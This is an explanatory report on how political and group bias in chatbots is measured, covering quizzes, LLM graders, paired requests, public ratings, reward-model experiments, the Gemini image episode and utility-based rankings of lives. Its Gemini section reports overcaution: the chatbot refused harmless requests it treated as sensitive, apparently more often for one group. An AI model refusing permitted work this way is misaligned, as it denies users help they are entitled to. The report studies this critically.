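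This explanation is plausible but not proven. A model that starts at 77% can rise by only 23 points, and that limit accounts for some of the difference between the two shifts. Some models may also have interpreted the added sentence as a request to answer as a conservative would, which is different from flattering one. Either way, a quiz score measures how a model answers one kind of user.

Details of the quiz also affect the scores. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Compass to eight open models from Google and Alibaba, varying the language, wording, answer order and other features across 300 combinations at a time. They also worked out the quiz's secret scoring formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers. Anyone who picks "strongly disagree", the first option, every time scores about 0 on the economic scale and +4.36 on the social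 one, which is well into the authoritarian range. So a model that tends to choose the first option would look authoritarian whatever the statements were about.

Researchers can offset this habit by reversing the order of the answers, but then a model that ignores the statements scores exactly at the centre. Google's smallest model in the study, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to the centre, and only 50% of its answers on the economic scale pointed left, the rate expected from guessing. For the largest Gemma model, the figure was 71%. A central score can therefore come from moderate answers, a failure to understand the quiz, or strong answers that cancel out. A comparison of 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters found moderate overall positions that concealed strongly partisan ones on particular topics.

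Debevc and colleagues also told the models to answer as centrists. The largest Gemma model then answered "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" to only 21% of the economic statements, down from 61%. But the instruction hardly changed the direction of its answers, and 64% of those on economics still pointed left.

Switching the quiz to another language often had a small effect, moving a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a 20-point scale. By comparison, changing one economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average. Having Alibaba's models reason at length before answering seemed to have a larger effect, putting their economic scores 1.9 points further left than direct multiple choice did, though only 12 prompts per model allowed an exact comparison.

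Quizzes from other countries give similar results. In the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), Stephanie Brandl describes how her team gave several chatbots a quiz that had matched Danish voters with candidates in 2022. All of them scored at or to the left of the Danish political centre. Quizzes may be more useful for tracking a model over time, because many of their flaws stay the same from one run to the next. Brookings used them to check whether seven chatbots had shifted in response to the change of government in Washington, and found that only Grok had moved noticeably.

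### Open questions scored by a model

Few people ask a chatbot to agree or disagree with 62 statements, so developers prefer to test written answers. These tests produce thousands of answers, which companies usually score with an LLM grader, a language model that scores another model's outputs.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. The grading model, GPT-5 thinking, checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. It then scores the answer from 0 (no bias) to 1.

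Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports an improvement of about 30% in its GPT-5 models. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Angry questions produced more, and angry liberal questions produced more than angry conservative ones.

These numbers mean little on their own. Even the reference answers OpenAI prepared to illustrate objectivity did not score 0. OpenAI also wrote the questions and the grading instructions, based them on its own rules for its models, and used one of those models as the grader. Some of its labels are disputable. One question labeled mildly liberal asks why conservatives oppose immigrants who cross the southern border. Many conservatives would reply that they oppose illegal immigration, not immigrants, and would place the question closer to the angry end.

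OpenAI also ran the grader on a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, code and homework, where political bias could hardly arise. Zu found that 3.9% of public chatbot conversations were political. If the same share of ChatGPT's responses were political, less than 0.26% of those, or about one in 390, would show signs of bias. That rate is still low, but it depends on what the grader counts as bias. OpenAI also excluded behaviour tied to web search, which matters for current political news.

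### Requests from opposite sides

Anthropic, which makes Claude, tests whether the model gives equal help to people on opposite political sides. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. One request might ask for an argument for the Democrats' health policy, and the other for an argument for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the pairs of answers, checking whether both had similar depth, effort and strength of evidence.

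In Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of the prompt pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 Maverick on 66%. Anthropic also measured how often answers acknowledged the opposing view. The models did less well on this measure, and Opus 4.1 scored highest with 46%. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok to 9% for Llama.

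This method has the advantage that nobody has to decide where the political centre is. It fits the definition of neutrality as equal help for opposing sides, but neither the method nor the definition settles how a model should answer a direct political question. Anthropic also tested only single replies, mostly on American politics, and weighted minor and major topics equally.

Claude ran with its usual system prompt, which Anthropic had recently updated with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. This is a fair test of what people get in Claude's own app, but a less fair comparison between companies, because Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

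To check its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had other models score a sample of the same answers. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise reached 85% agreement. But high agreement is easy to get when most answers pass. Two graders who each approved 90% of pairs of answers at random would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

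According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, disagreed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and that people disagree, but Claude did not pass such pairs. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts such an evasive answer as help.

Anthropic has published political assessments of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025. It released this test for others to use, so its scores are easier to check than OpenAI's, although anyone who reuses the test also adopts its choice of topics.

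### Ratings by the public

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured slant by asking 10,007 Americans to compare answers to 30 contested questions from 24 models made by eight companies. The participants did not know which model had written each answer. Across 180,126 judgements, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

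Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven. People rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, with four times the perceived slant of Google's, and those of Elon Musk's xAI second. The perceived slant of the models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek was small enough that it could be due to chance. On 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left.

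The answers to the death penalty question show what raters were reacting to. An Alibaba model wrote that abolition would promote fairness and show that human life always has value. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and raters placed the answer on the left. A Google model gave arguments from both sides and noted that the states are divided, and raters saw its answer as neutral.

The researchers repeated the exercise with the models available in late summer 2025. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Grok now ranked as the most left-leaning of the major models, despite Musk's campaign against "woke" AI. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models shown.

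These ratings measure public perception, which may differ from the truth. Hall concedes that a correct answer can strike people as slanted and a false one as neutral. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing questions that depend mostly on values, so their results are of little use for judging answers to questions like whether vaccines are safe. They told Fox Business (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*) that they wanted to assess how users perceive a model's default slant, not what its maker intended. Large surveys are also too expensive to repeat with every new release, which is one reason companies rely on LLM graders.

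### The Washington Post test

In June 2026, *The Washington Post* asked six models political questions designed by researchers and sorted the answers by whether they gave only left-wing arguments, only right-wing ones, or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* quotes the Post's Kevin Schaul, who wrote that chatbots "have clear political leanings" that can conflict with their makers' promises.

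The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 presented only left-wing arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative and Christian, did so in 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 7% and gave both sides in the other 93%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 30 questions per model, so Claude and Grok probably differed by a single answer.

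The Post told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. A critic reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got results close to the Post's, and then relaxed the conditions step by step. The table shows how often each model gave only left-wing arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
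| Replication without the whole system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The critic's own figure for Claude was 38.0% with the Post's full instructions. The 30-word limit clearly affects the result, since it leaves little room for a second argument. The instruction not to give "the essay" a title probably does too. The critic suspects that the word "essay" prompts a model to argue for one side. Further trials pointed that way, but the differences were within the margin of error.

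One of the "fringe" questions is whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The Post counted support for this as the right-wing answer, though few Republicans would give it. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the answer labelled left and at least 30% of Republicans favour the one labelled right. The rule is sensible but has a large effect. The critic's percentages fit five runs of 30 questions, with 19 questions left after the exclusions. If so, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers to roughly 65% of the excluded questions, and the fall from 34.0% to 15.8% comes entirely from excluding those answers.

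The Post's 30-word limit is partly defensible. Many people want short answers, even if few ask for a 30-word essay, and it is useful to know which side a model presents when it has room for only one. A model that gives both sides' arguments whenever it has space, but sides with the left whenever it has to choose, isn't neutral by most definitions.

Because mentioning both sides is a low bar, the critic scored the answers again under a stricter rubric that also covered signs of a preference for one side. By this measure, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some leftward preference, although only 21.1% failed to give right-wing arguments serious consideration. For Claude, the figures were 29.5% and zero. In a further rating of overall leaning, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were rated left of centre, most of them only moderately, and 81.1% of Claude's were rated even-handed. The earlier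 figure of 15.8% for GPT-5.5 and the 72.6% here seem to describe the same set of answers.

The graders were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, newer models from the two companies under test. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the Post's labels on 178 of 180 answers, so the critic and the Post disagree about the instructions and the questions, but hardly at all about how to label an answer. Fable accepted only about 85% of GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements, and it tended to count an answer as two-sided even if the answer gave right-wing ideas little credence. The critic checked small samples by hand, but that can't replace asking conservatives and liberals what they think of the answers.

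The critic and The Decoder also point out that facts sometimes favour one side. There is good evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and a model that reports it will look left-wing in a country whose Republican president supports tariffs. The critic notes that before Trump, most Republicans cited the same evidence with pride. A test that rewards a model for presenting both sides can't distinguish slant from an accurate answer on such a question.

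### The user, the language and the length of the conversation

If a model adjusts its politics to the person asking, as Törnberg and Schimmel found, tests that send questions from a blank account may miss what real users see. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton had 160 Americans in five states with competitive Senate races question ChatGPT from their own accounts in the last days before the November midterms. Each person asked every question twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two LLM graders from different companies rated the answers from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans).

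Asking twice with memory and twice without was important because ChatGPT words its answer differently each time. The researchers took the average difference between answers with and without memory and subtracted the average difference between answers given in the same setting. This left a memory effect of about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party. These preliminary results suggest that personalisation in ordinary use shifts answers much less than an explicit statement of party did in Törnberg and Schimmel's study.

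The Princeton team found outright endorsements of a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. A study by the research studio Convovo seems to contradict this. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article, says the studio asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92% of the time. OpenAI objected that the studio had used the developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

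Both results can be right, because one describes how ChatGPT answers when it is free to stay neutral, and the other describes which side a model picks when the user doesn't allow neutrality. The forced choice also shows that a model's party preference can differ from its positions on issues. In the Post's test, an earlier version of Grok gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones, but it took an exclusively right-wing position on transgender rights, in line with Musk's public stance.

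Language can matter more than it did in the Compass study. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had four models write letters, plots, reports and other texts in English and Chinese about 60 issues concerning the United States or China. On the Chinese issues, DeepSeek-V3 wrote purely favourable text 10.9% of the time in English and 30.2% in Chinese. For Meta's Llama 3.3, the figures were 7.0% and 16.7%. Averaged over all the issues, switching the language changed the models' stances slightly more than switching between American and Chinese models did. The topics probably explain much of the difference from the Compass study, because the Compass uses general statements, whereas Chinese and English writing about Taiwan or Xi Jinping differs a great deal. An American company's English-language test is therefore a poor guide to the answers its users get in Chinese.

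Long conversations seem to change how firmly a model takes a side more than which side it takes. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had eight models play a part in 20 four-stage stories, such as one about a city that becomes a sanctuary for immigrants. The pressure to take a position grew with each stage. On a scale from 0 to 5, the models' commitment to a position averaged 4.47 during the stories, compared with 3.08 when the researchers asked a direct political question. The models' overall lean hardly changed over the stories, with an average shift of 0.61 on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Grok moved furthest, by 8.44 points to the right.

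### When the grader has a slant

Khetan and Khetan tested their three LLM graders on texts of known political leaning. On a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning, the graders gave a left-wing text an average of +50.1, a right-wing text −62.3 and a balanced text +15.5. They clearly separated left from right, but scored the balanced text as left-leaning. Subtracting 15.5 from the main test scores would move Claude from about +25 to about +10, and Grok from −8 to about −23. This correction is rough because it relies on a single balanced text, but it is large compared with the scores themselves.

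The three graders agreed closely with one another, so comparing their scores would not have revealed the problem. Other researchers have found errors in the same direction. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) report in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models also recognised only 19.2% of far-left articles and 2.0% of far-right ones. The classifier that Ceron and colleagues used on training data made the same error with neutral news.

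If graders commonly mistake neutral text for left-wing text, tests that depend on them exaggerate how far left the models lean. The tests could also understate the lean, because a grader trained on data similar to the model's may treat slanted framing as normal. Hall raises this objection to companies grading their own models, and adds that LLM graders in his team's research often disagreed with the public about the same answers. He also doubts that people will trust a score a company gives its own product, however careful the method.

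Researchers can reduce the problem by checking a grader against people before relying on it. Lim and Röttger asked trained annotators to label 500 answers, then tried six models as graders. They kept Gemini 2.5 Flash, which matched the annotators best, with a macro-F1 of 0.81. Researchers can also measure differences between answers. In the Princeton audit, each grader was given all four answers to a question together, with no indication of which had used memory. If a grader scored everything half a point too far left, the error would cancel out when the researchers compared the answers.

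### Results that hold up when the method changes

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2025) combined several methods. He counted phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, such as "gun violence" and "balanced budget", in text from 20 chatbots. He had GPT-4o mini label the chatbots' policy proposals and judge how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures, and he gave them three political quizzes. The chatbots leaned left on average by every method.

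Each of these methods has a flaw. Rozado notes that Democrats' favourite phrases may be more common in everyday English, and the labels for the proposals and the public figures depend on a grader from OpenAI. But quizzes need no grader, and Westwood and his colleagues used human graders, so slanted graders can't explain the whole result. Törnberg and Schimmel compared the models with actual Democrats and Republicans, which answers the objection that the centre of a quiz is arbitrary. There is therefore good evidence that most chatbots lean left on American issues when users say nothing about their politics.

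The ranking of companies is much less stable, as the results for three of them show.

| Test | Measure | Gemini | Grok | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four methods combined, January 2025 | Rank among 20 chatbots, 1 = least biased | 19 and 20 | 2 | 17 (GPT-4o) |
| Public ratings, May 2025 | Perceived left slant of each company's models | Lowest | Second highest | Highest |
| Opposite requests, November 2025 | Even-handed pairs | 97% | 96% | 89% |
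| Role-play, 2026 | −100 (right) to +100 (left) | +28 | −8 | +29 |
| Short answers, June 2026 | Left-wing arguments only | 7% | 40% | 80% |

Some of these differences may be real changes, because the tests used different versions of the models, but that can't explain all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score in Anthropic's test, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for furthest left among the six models Törnberg and Schimmel tested on the Compass. Grok is among the least biased chatbots in one row and among the most left-leaning in the next. OpenAI's models score relatively badly in most rows, which makes that result somewhat more credible than any single score.

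The size of the measured lean depends even more on the method, as GPT-5.5's range of 15.8% to 80% shows. Readers can learn very little from a percentage without knowing the questions, instructions and grader used to produce it. Companies could show progress more convincingly by running an old and a new model through the same published test and having people from both parties rate a sample of the answers.

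## Can a model be truthful, fair to groups and neutral at once?

On most questions, a model can be truthful, fair to groups and politically neutral at once. This requires developers to use evidence to settle questions of fact, stay neutral on questions of value, and judge fairness by whether the model treats people equally. Many well-known failures come from applying a sensible rule to the wrong kind of question. The remaining conflicts are hard because people disagree about which questions are factual and which differences between groups are unjust.

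### Does training for truth make a model lean left?

OpenAI treats objectivity and freedom from political bias as a single goal for ChatGPT. Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that the two conflict, because a model trained to be honest and harmless is bound to lean left. Part of his evidence comes from an experiment reported in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT.

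Fulay and colleagues studied the reward models used in post-training. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic in each pair. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, and the right-leaning one calls for less to promote innovation and growth. A reward model leans left if it scores the left-leaning statements higher on average.

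The researchers began with three existing reward models trained on human preferences, and all three leaned left. The larger ones leaned further left, but the models also differed in training data, so size may not be the reason.

The people who supplied the preferences might have passed on their own politics. To remove that influence, the researchers took base models of three sizes and trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. The four datasets covered facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions that tend to elicit false answers from models, and simple facts written by language models. The researchers also removed the political content they found, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. The reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset.

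The lean varied widely by topic. The table combines the researchers' estimates of the general lean and of the lean for each topic. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
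| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

One explanation for the lean is that the left's positions fit expert consensus better on some issues. If this were the main reason, the models trained on facts should lean furthest left on climate change, where the scientific consensus is strong. But they leaned about three times as far left on labour unions, and they preferred the conservative statements on the death penalty, which scientific facts can't settle. The explanation fits the models trained on human preferences a little better, since they leaned furthest left on climate change. But they leaned almost as far on animal rights, where the debate is largely moral.

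The datasets might also be skewed in ways that a search for political content misses, as *Identifying Political Bias in AI* suggests in Communications of the ACM. The article also raises the possibility that the models already associate truth with some political positions before the extra training, which would then strengthen the association. Professional journalism makes up more of the left-leaning text in pretraining data than of the right-leaning text, so a model might learn to associate the style of reliable reporting with left-leaning views, though nobody has tested this directly.

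A simpler version of the same idea is that the reward models respond to a statement's style rather than its political stance. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more words like "not", a model could learn to give statements with those words lower scores. Fulay and colleagues checked this with a simple program that could learn only from sequences of up to three words. Its political lean resembled that of the reward models on the dataset of facts written by language models, but not on the other three datasets. Wording therefore explains at most part of the result, although a program this simple can't detect differences in overall tone.

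Some of the lean may come from the test statements. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights as other citizens. The right-leaning one is that marriage is only for a man and a woman and that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. Many conservatives would agree with the left-leaning statement and object to part of the right-leaning one. A reward model that scored the left-leaning statement higher might have done so only because it is milder.

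Most of the statements are also about what people ought to do, so they aren't true or false in the way a scientific claim is. The experiment therefore shows that teaching a model to prefer true statements can also change how it scores opinions, not that left-wing positions are truer. A developer who trains a model for accuracy should check its politics afterwards.

Later studies disagree about whether a model's size affects its political lean. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers seven models and 14 languages, reports that larger models lean further towards the libertarian left. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) finds that size matters little among open post-trained models, and that base models are close to neutral until post-training moves them left. Hagendorff also thinks the lean comes from post-training, but the Olmo 3 base model already leaned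 left before post-training.

*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) came closer to testing truthfulness, by asking models questions that contained false claims about German parties. When a GPT model clearly knew the facts, it rejected 57% of false claims about the far-right AfD, the highest rate for any party, followed by 52% for the Left party. It had no firmly wrong information about the AfD or the centre-right CDU/CSU, but had some about left-leaning parties. A model can therefore lean left in its opinions and still know more about parties on the right. Counting corrections is also a poor way to measure slant, because correcting a falsehood about a party may help that party.

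### Is a left lean inevitable?

Apart from his argument about truth, Hagendorff argues that the values developers train into models, avoiding harm and treating people fairly, fit progressive morality better than conservative morality. Conservatives also care about loyalty, authority, tradition and the sacred, and he finds no instructions to honour these in the major companies' published principles. He concludes that researchers should stop calling the resulting progressive lean a bias, because removing it would make models less ethical.

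A conservative could accept almost all of this description and draw the opposite conclusion. If the lean comes from values that companies chose, they could have given more weight to other values. Hagendorff also supports his case with research that links conservatives to rigid thinking and right-wing governments to worse public health, but these are averages and don't show which side has the better argument about a particular tax.

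Earlier tests also suggest that a political lean isn't inevitable. Stray and colleagues found that people on both sides liked GPT's balanced answers about equally, and Gemini nearly always gave both sides' arguments in the *Washington Post* test. A model can summarise two positions on school vouchers without lying or harming anyone. Training for honesty and harmlessness may push a model to the left, but developers can offset much of that push on questions where honesty doesn't require taking a side.

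### False balance

On factual questions, neutrality can conflict with truthfulness. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 95% likely to be true. An answer that gives supporters and opponents equal room, without indicating who has better evidence, suggests that the chance is about 50%. This false balance misleads the reader by about 45 percentage points, even if every sentence in the answer is correct. A truthful answer can mention the opponents, but it has to make clear how weak their evidence is.

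Hagendorff is right that a model could look more neutral on climate science or vaccines by being less honest. But honesty and neutrality conflict on fewer questions than he suggests. Whether human activity is warming the planet is a factual question, while whether the United States should tax carbon depends partly on facts, such as how far a tax would cut emissions, and partly on how much people today should pay to protect people in the future. A model can say that human activity is warming the planet and still present the full case against a carbon tax.

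This suggests a rule of following the evidence on facts and staying neutral on values, but a question can become political without any change in the evidence. When a party's leaders begin to doubt a vaccine, an answer about its safety that was uncontroversial a year earlier starts to look partisan. The evidence on tariffs also came to look partisan when the Republican Party changed its position. Fulay and colleagues list this among the limits of their work, because any factual issue can become politicised and any political issue can stop being controversial.

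A test that defines left and right by the parties' current positions will give the same model a different score after a party changes its position. If a developer retrained the model to restore its score, the parties would in effect decide its answers about vaccines. Party positions are a reasonable guide to people's values, but they shouldn't determine what a model presents as fact.

Conservatives can fairly reply that "expert consensus" often includes value judgments as well as facts. Studies may show that closing schools slows an epidemic, but they can't show how much lost schooling that is worth. A model that reports "schools should close" as the scientific view takes a political side. Experts can also be wrong, and a model that overstates their certainty is inaccurate even when they turn out to be right. So the model should separate what researchers have measured from what they recommend,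 and report how certain the researchers are.

A developer can also check whether a model applies the same standard to both parties, for instance by giving it claims with equally strong evidence, half of which favor each party. If the model accepts the left's claims more readily, that is both political slant and a factual error, so correcting it makes the model more truthful and more neutral. The model may still reject more claims from one party than from the other. This does not indicate slant if that party makes more false claims, though its supporters are unlikely to be convinced.

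### The Gemini images

The best-known clash between truth and representation came in February 2024, a few weeks after Google's Gemini chatbot began letting users create images of people. The technology site MobileSyrup reported that Gemini drew racially diverse groups when users asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and added people who weren't white to pictures of America's Founding Fathers. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* said that the images often downplayed or ignored white people.

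Morris (2024) reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics, including Elon Musk, called Google "woke". Musk also accused the company of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", according to Eastern Mirror (2024). On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

The next day, Google published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), an explanation by senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan. He said Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests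 that it treated as sensitive.

Raghavan's account fits the images well. It attributes the fault to the product's tuning, so the episode is weak evidence about the effects of diverse training data. A model trained on thousands of accurate paintings of the Founding Fathers could still draw them wrongly if it were instructed to vary people's appearance.

Raghavan's account is less complete on the refusals. Fox Business reported that Gemini had refused to show pictures of white people, and excessive caution alone doesn't explain why the refusals would fall on one group. Raghavan says only that Google didn't want Gemini to refuse images of any group. Google had an interest in calling the episode a technical mistake, and its critics had an interest in calling it proof of the company's politics. Both can be partly right, since somebody at Google decided that variety was important and the company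 failed to check how the tuning would affect historical requests.

The conflict mostly disappears once a developer separates requests that specify a person's identity from requests that leave it open, such as "a nurse". Suppose 90% of nurses in a country are women. A model that always draws the most typical nurse will draw no men in a hundred pictures, when an accurate set would contain about ten. More variety would therefore make the set more accurate. A set of 50 men and 50 women would overrepresent men, which some people would welcome as a way to weaken a stereotype and others would call propaganda.

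A prompt for "George Washington" specifies the identity, and so does one for "a Black teacher", which is one of Raghavan's examples. Varying the identity in these cases is an error.

Some historical requests allow only a limited range of accurate pictures. Nearly all American senators in the nineteenth century were white men, but Mississippi sent two Black men to the Senate in the 1870s. A picture of a Black senator in 1875 can therefore be accurate, but not one of a female senator that year. A set of four pictures showing mostly Black senators would be misleading, even if each was possible on its own. A user may also want an inaccurate picture, for example to plan a play with a multiracial cast of Founding Fathers, and the model can draw one without deceiving anyone.

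### When is a difference between groups a bias?

Fairness to groups conflicts with neutrality more deeply, because people on the left and right often disagree about what is unfair, as they do over rules on hate speech. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a leaflet arguing that marriage is only for a man and a woman. Some people see that view as an ordinary religious belief, and others as an attack on gay people's equality. Whether the chatbot writes the leaflet or refuses, somebody will see its choice as political.

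Hagendorff observes that company rules against hate speech and exclusionary content contain many liberal moral assumptions about inclusion and non-discrimination, and he approves of them. A company could instead ban only threats and slurs, whichever group they target. More people would agree with that rule, but it would allow a lot of material that the people it describes find degrading. With a broader rule, the company would protect those people better but take sides in more disputes. Companies also have to decide whether to treat an insult against white people the same as one against Black people, or to take account of which groups have suffered more from such insults.

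### How models weigh lives

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models value people's lives equally. It made them choose between two outcomes, such as saving some number of people from one country or some number from another. The prompt allowed only the answers "A" and "B". The researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, then gave the outcomes the scores, called utilities, that best explained the model's choices.

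For each group, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here b is higher for groups that the model's choices favor, and a measures how strongly the number of people affects those choices. If two groups have the same a, one person from the favored group counts as much as e^(d/a) people from the other, where d is the difference in b. With a = 1 and d = 2.3, the exchange rate is about ten to one.

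By this method, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and one atheist life roughly ten Christian lives. The same model may deny having such preferences when asked directly. The rankings hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions, added typos, relabelled the options or put the questions after long passages of code.

These ratios are easy to misread. In the example above, if a fell from 1 to 0.5, the same difference between the groups would give an exchange rate of about a hundred to one. A model whose choices depend only weakly on the number of lives will therefore produce extreme exchange rates even if its preference between groups is small.

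The method also gave the model no way to rate the lives as equal. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o about the same countries using a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and the model chose the middle for every pair. Without that option, the unequal ranking came back. Tam points out the same weakness in political quizzes, which rule out a balanced answer by forcing a choice.

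The forced answers still matter despite the neutral ones. If the model had no leaning, its forced choices should have been random, and they weren't. Someone might also one day use a model for a decision that requires a choice, such as which patients to treat first. But the two kinds of answer show what the model does under different instructions, so it is wrong to describe the exchange rate as the model's true opinion and the neutral answer as a cover for it.

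Even forced choices depend on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order stayed much the same, with saving lives above receiving money, but the finer rankings changed. For the typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of the two utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. Rankings of lives in different regions were among the least stable, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked them in almost the same order every time. Rewording the questions, the check that Mazeika and colleagues relied on, had much less effect than changing the task.

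Some of the preferences may be reactions to the wording of a group's name. In an informal replication on newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other group in the immigration test and "illegal aliens" less than almost any other, though the two terms describe the same people. A score that depends so much on the label measures the label's connotations at least as much as a view of the people.

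Evidence is mixed on whether the preferences affect a model's other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models chose the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that, across 8,400 blind comparisons, models did no better work when it was linked to outcomes they ranked highly. That study also shows how much the rankings differ between models. Among the religious groups, a DeepSeek model gave its highest score to saving Christians, whom GPT-4o had ranked far below atheists.

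The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but it ranks famous people, companies and countries instead of lives. It discards any refusal to choose, so it too leaves out the answer a neutral model would most likely give.

### Accuracy or ideology?

For some people, correcting such disparities is simply a matter of accuracy. If a model gives different answers about two people who differ only in nationality, and nationality has no bearing on the question, at least one answer must be wrong. Conservatives have as much reason as the left to make this argument when a model ranks Americans and Christians low. Developers can test for the problem by changing the group and keeping everything else the same. Few people on either side would defend a model that failed this test when asked whose life to save.

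The argument that corrections import an ideology is stronger when the groups differ in some relevant way. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and each of two groups has 100 applicants. In one group 60 would repay, and in the other 45 would. A perfectly accurate model approves 60 and 45. It applies the same standard to everyone, but the groups get unequal results. To approve 60 people in each group, the bank would have to lend to 15 people who won't repay. However good the training data is, the model can't be both perfectly accurate and equal in its results.

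Supporters of a correction reply that the difference in repayment may itself come from past discrimination, which left one group with lower savings and worse jobs. On this view, a model that only predicts repayment continues that injustice. Opponents reply that the bank is judging people by their group to fix a problem that neither these borrowers nor this bank caused. Both sides can accept every number in the example and still disagree about what a fair bank owes people, so a developer who chooses either standard has taken a position. The dispute also extends to the law. Brookings notes that Executive Order 14319 lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among its examples of ideological concepts.

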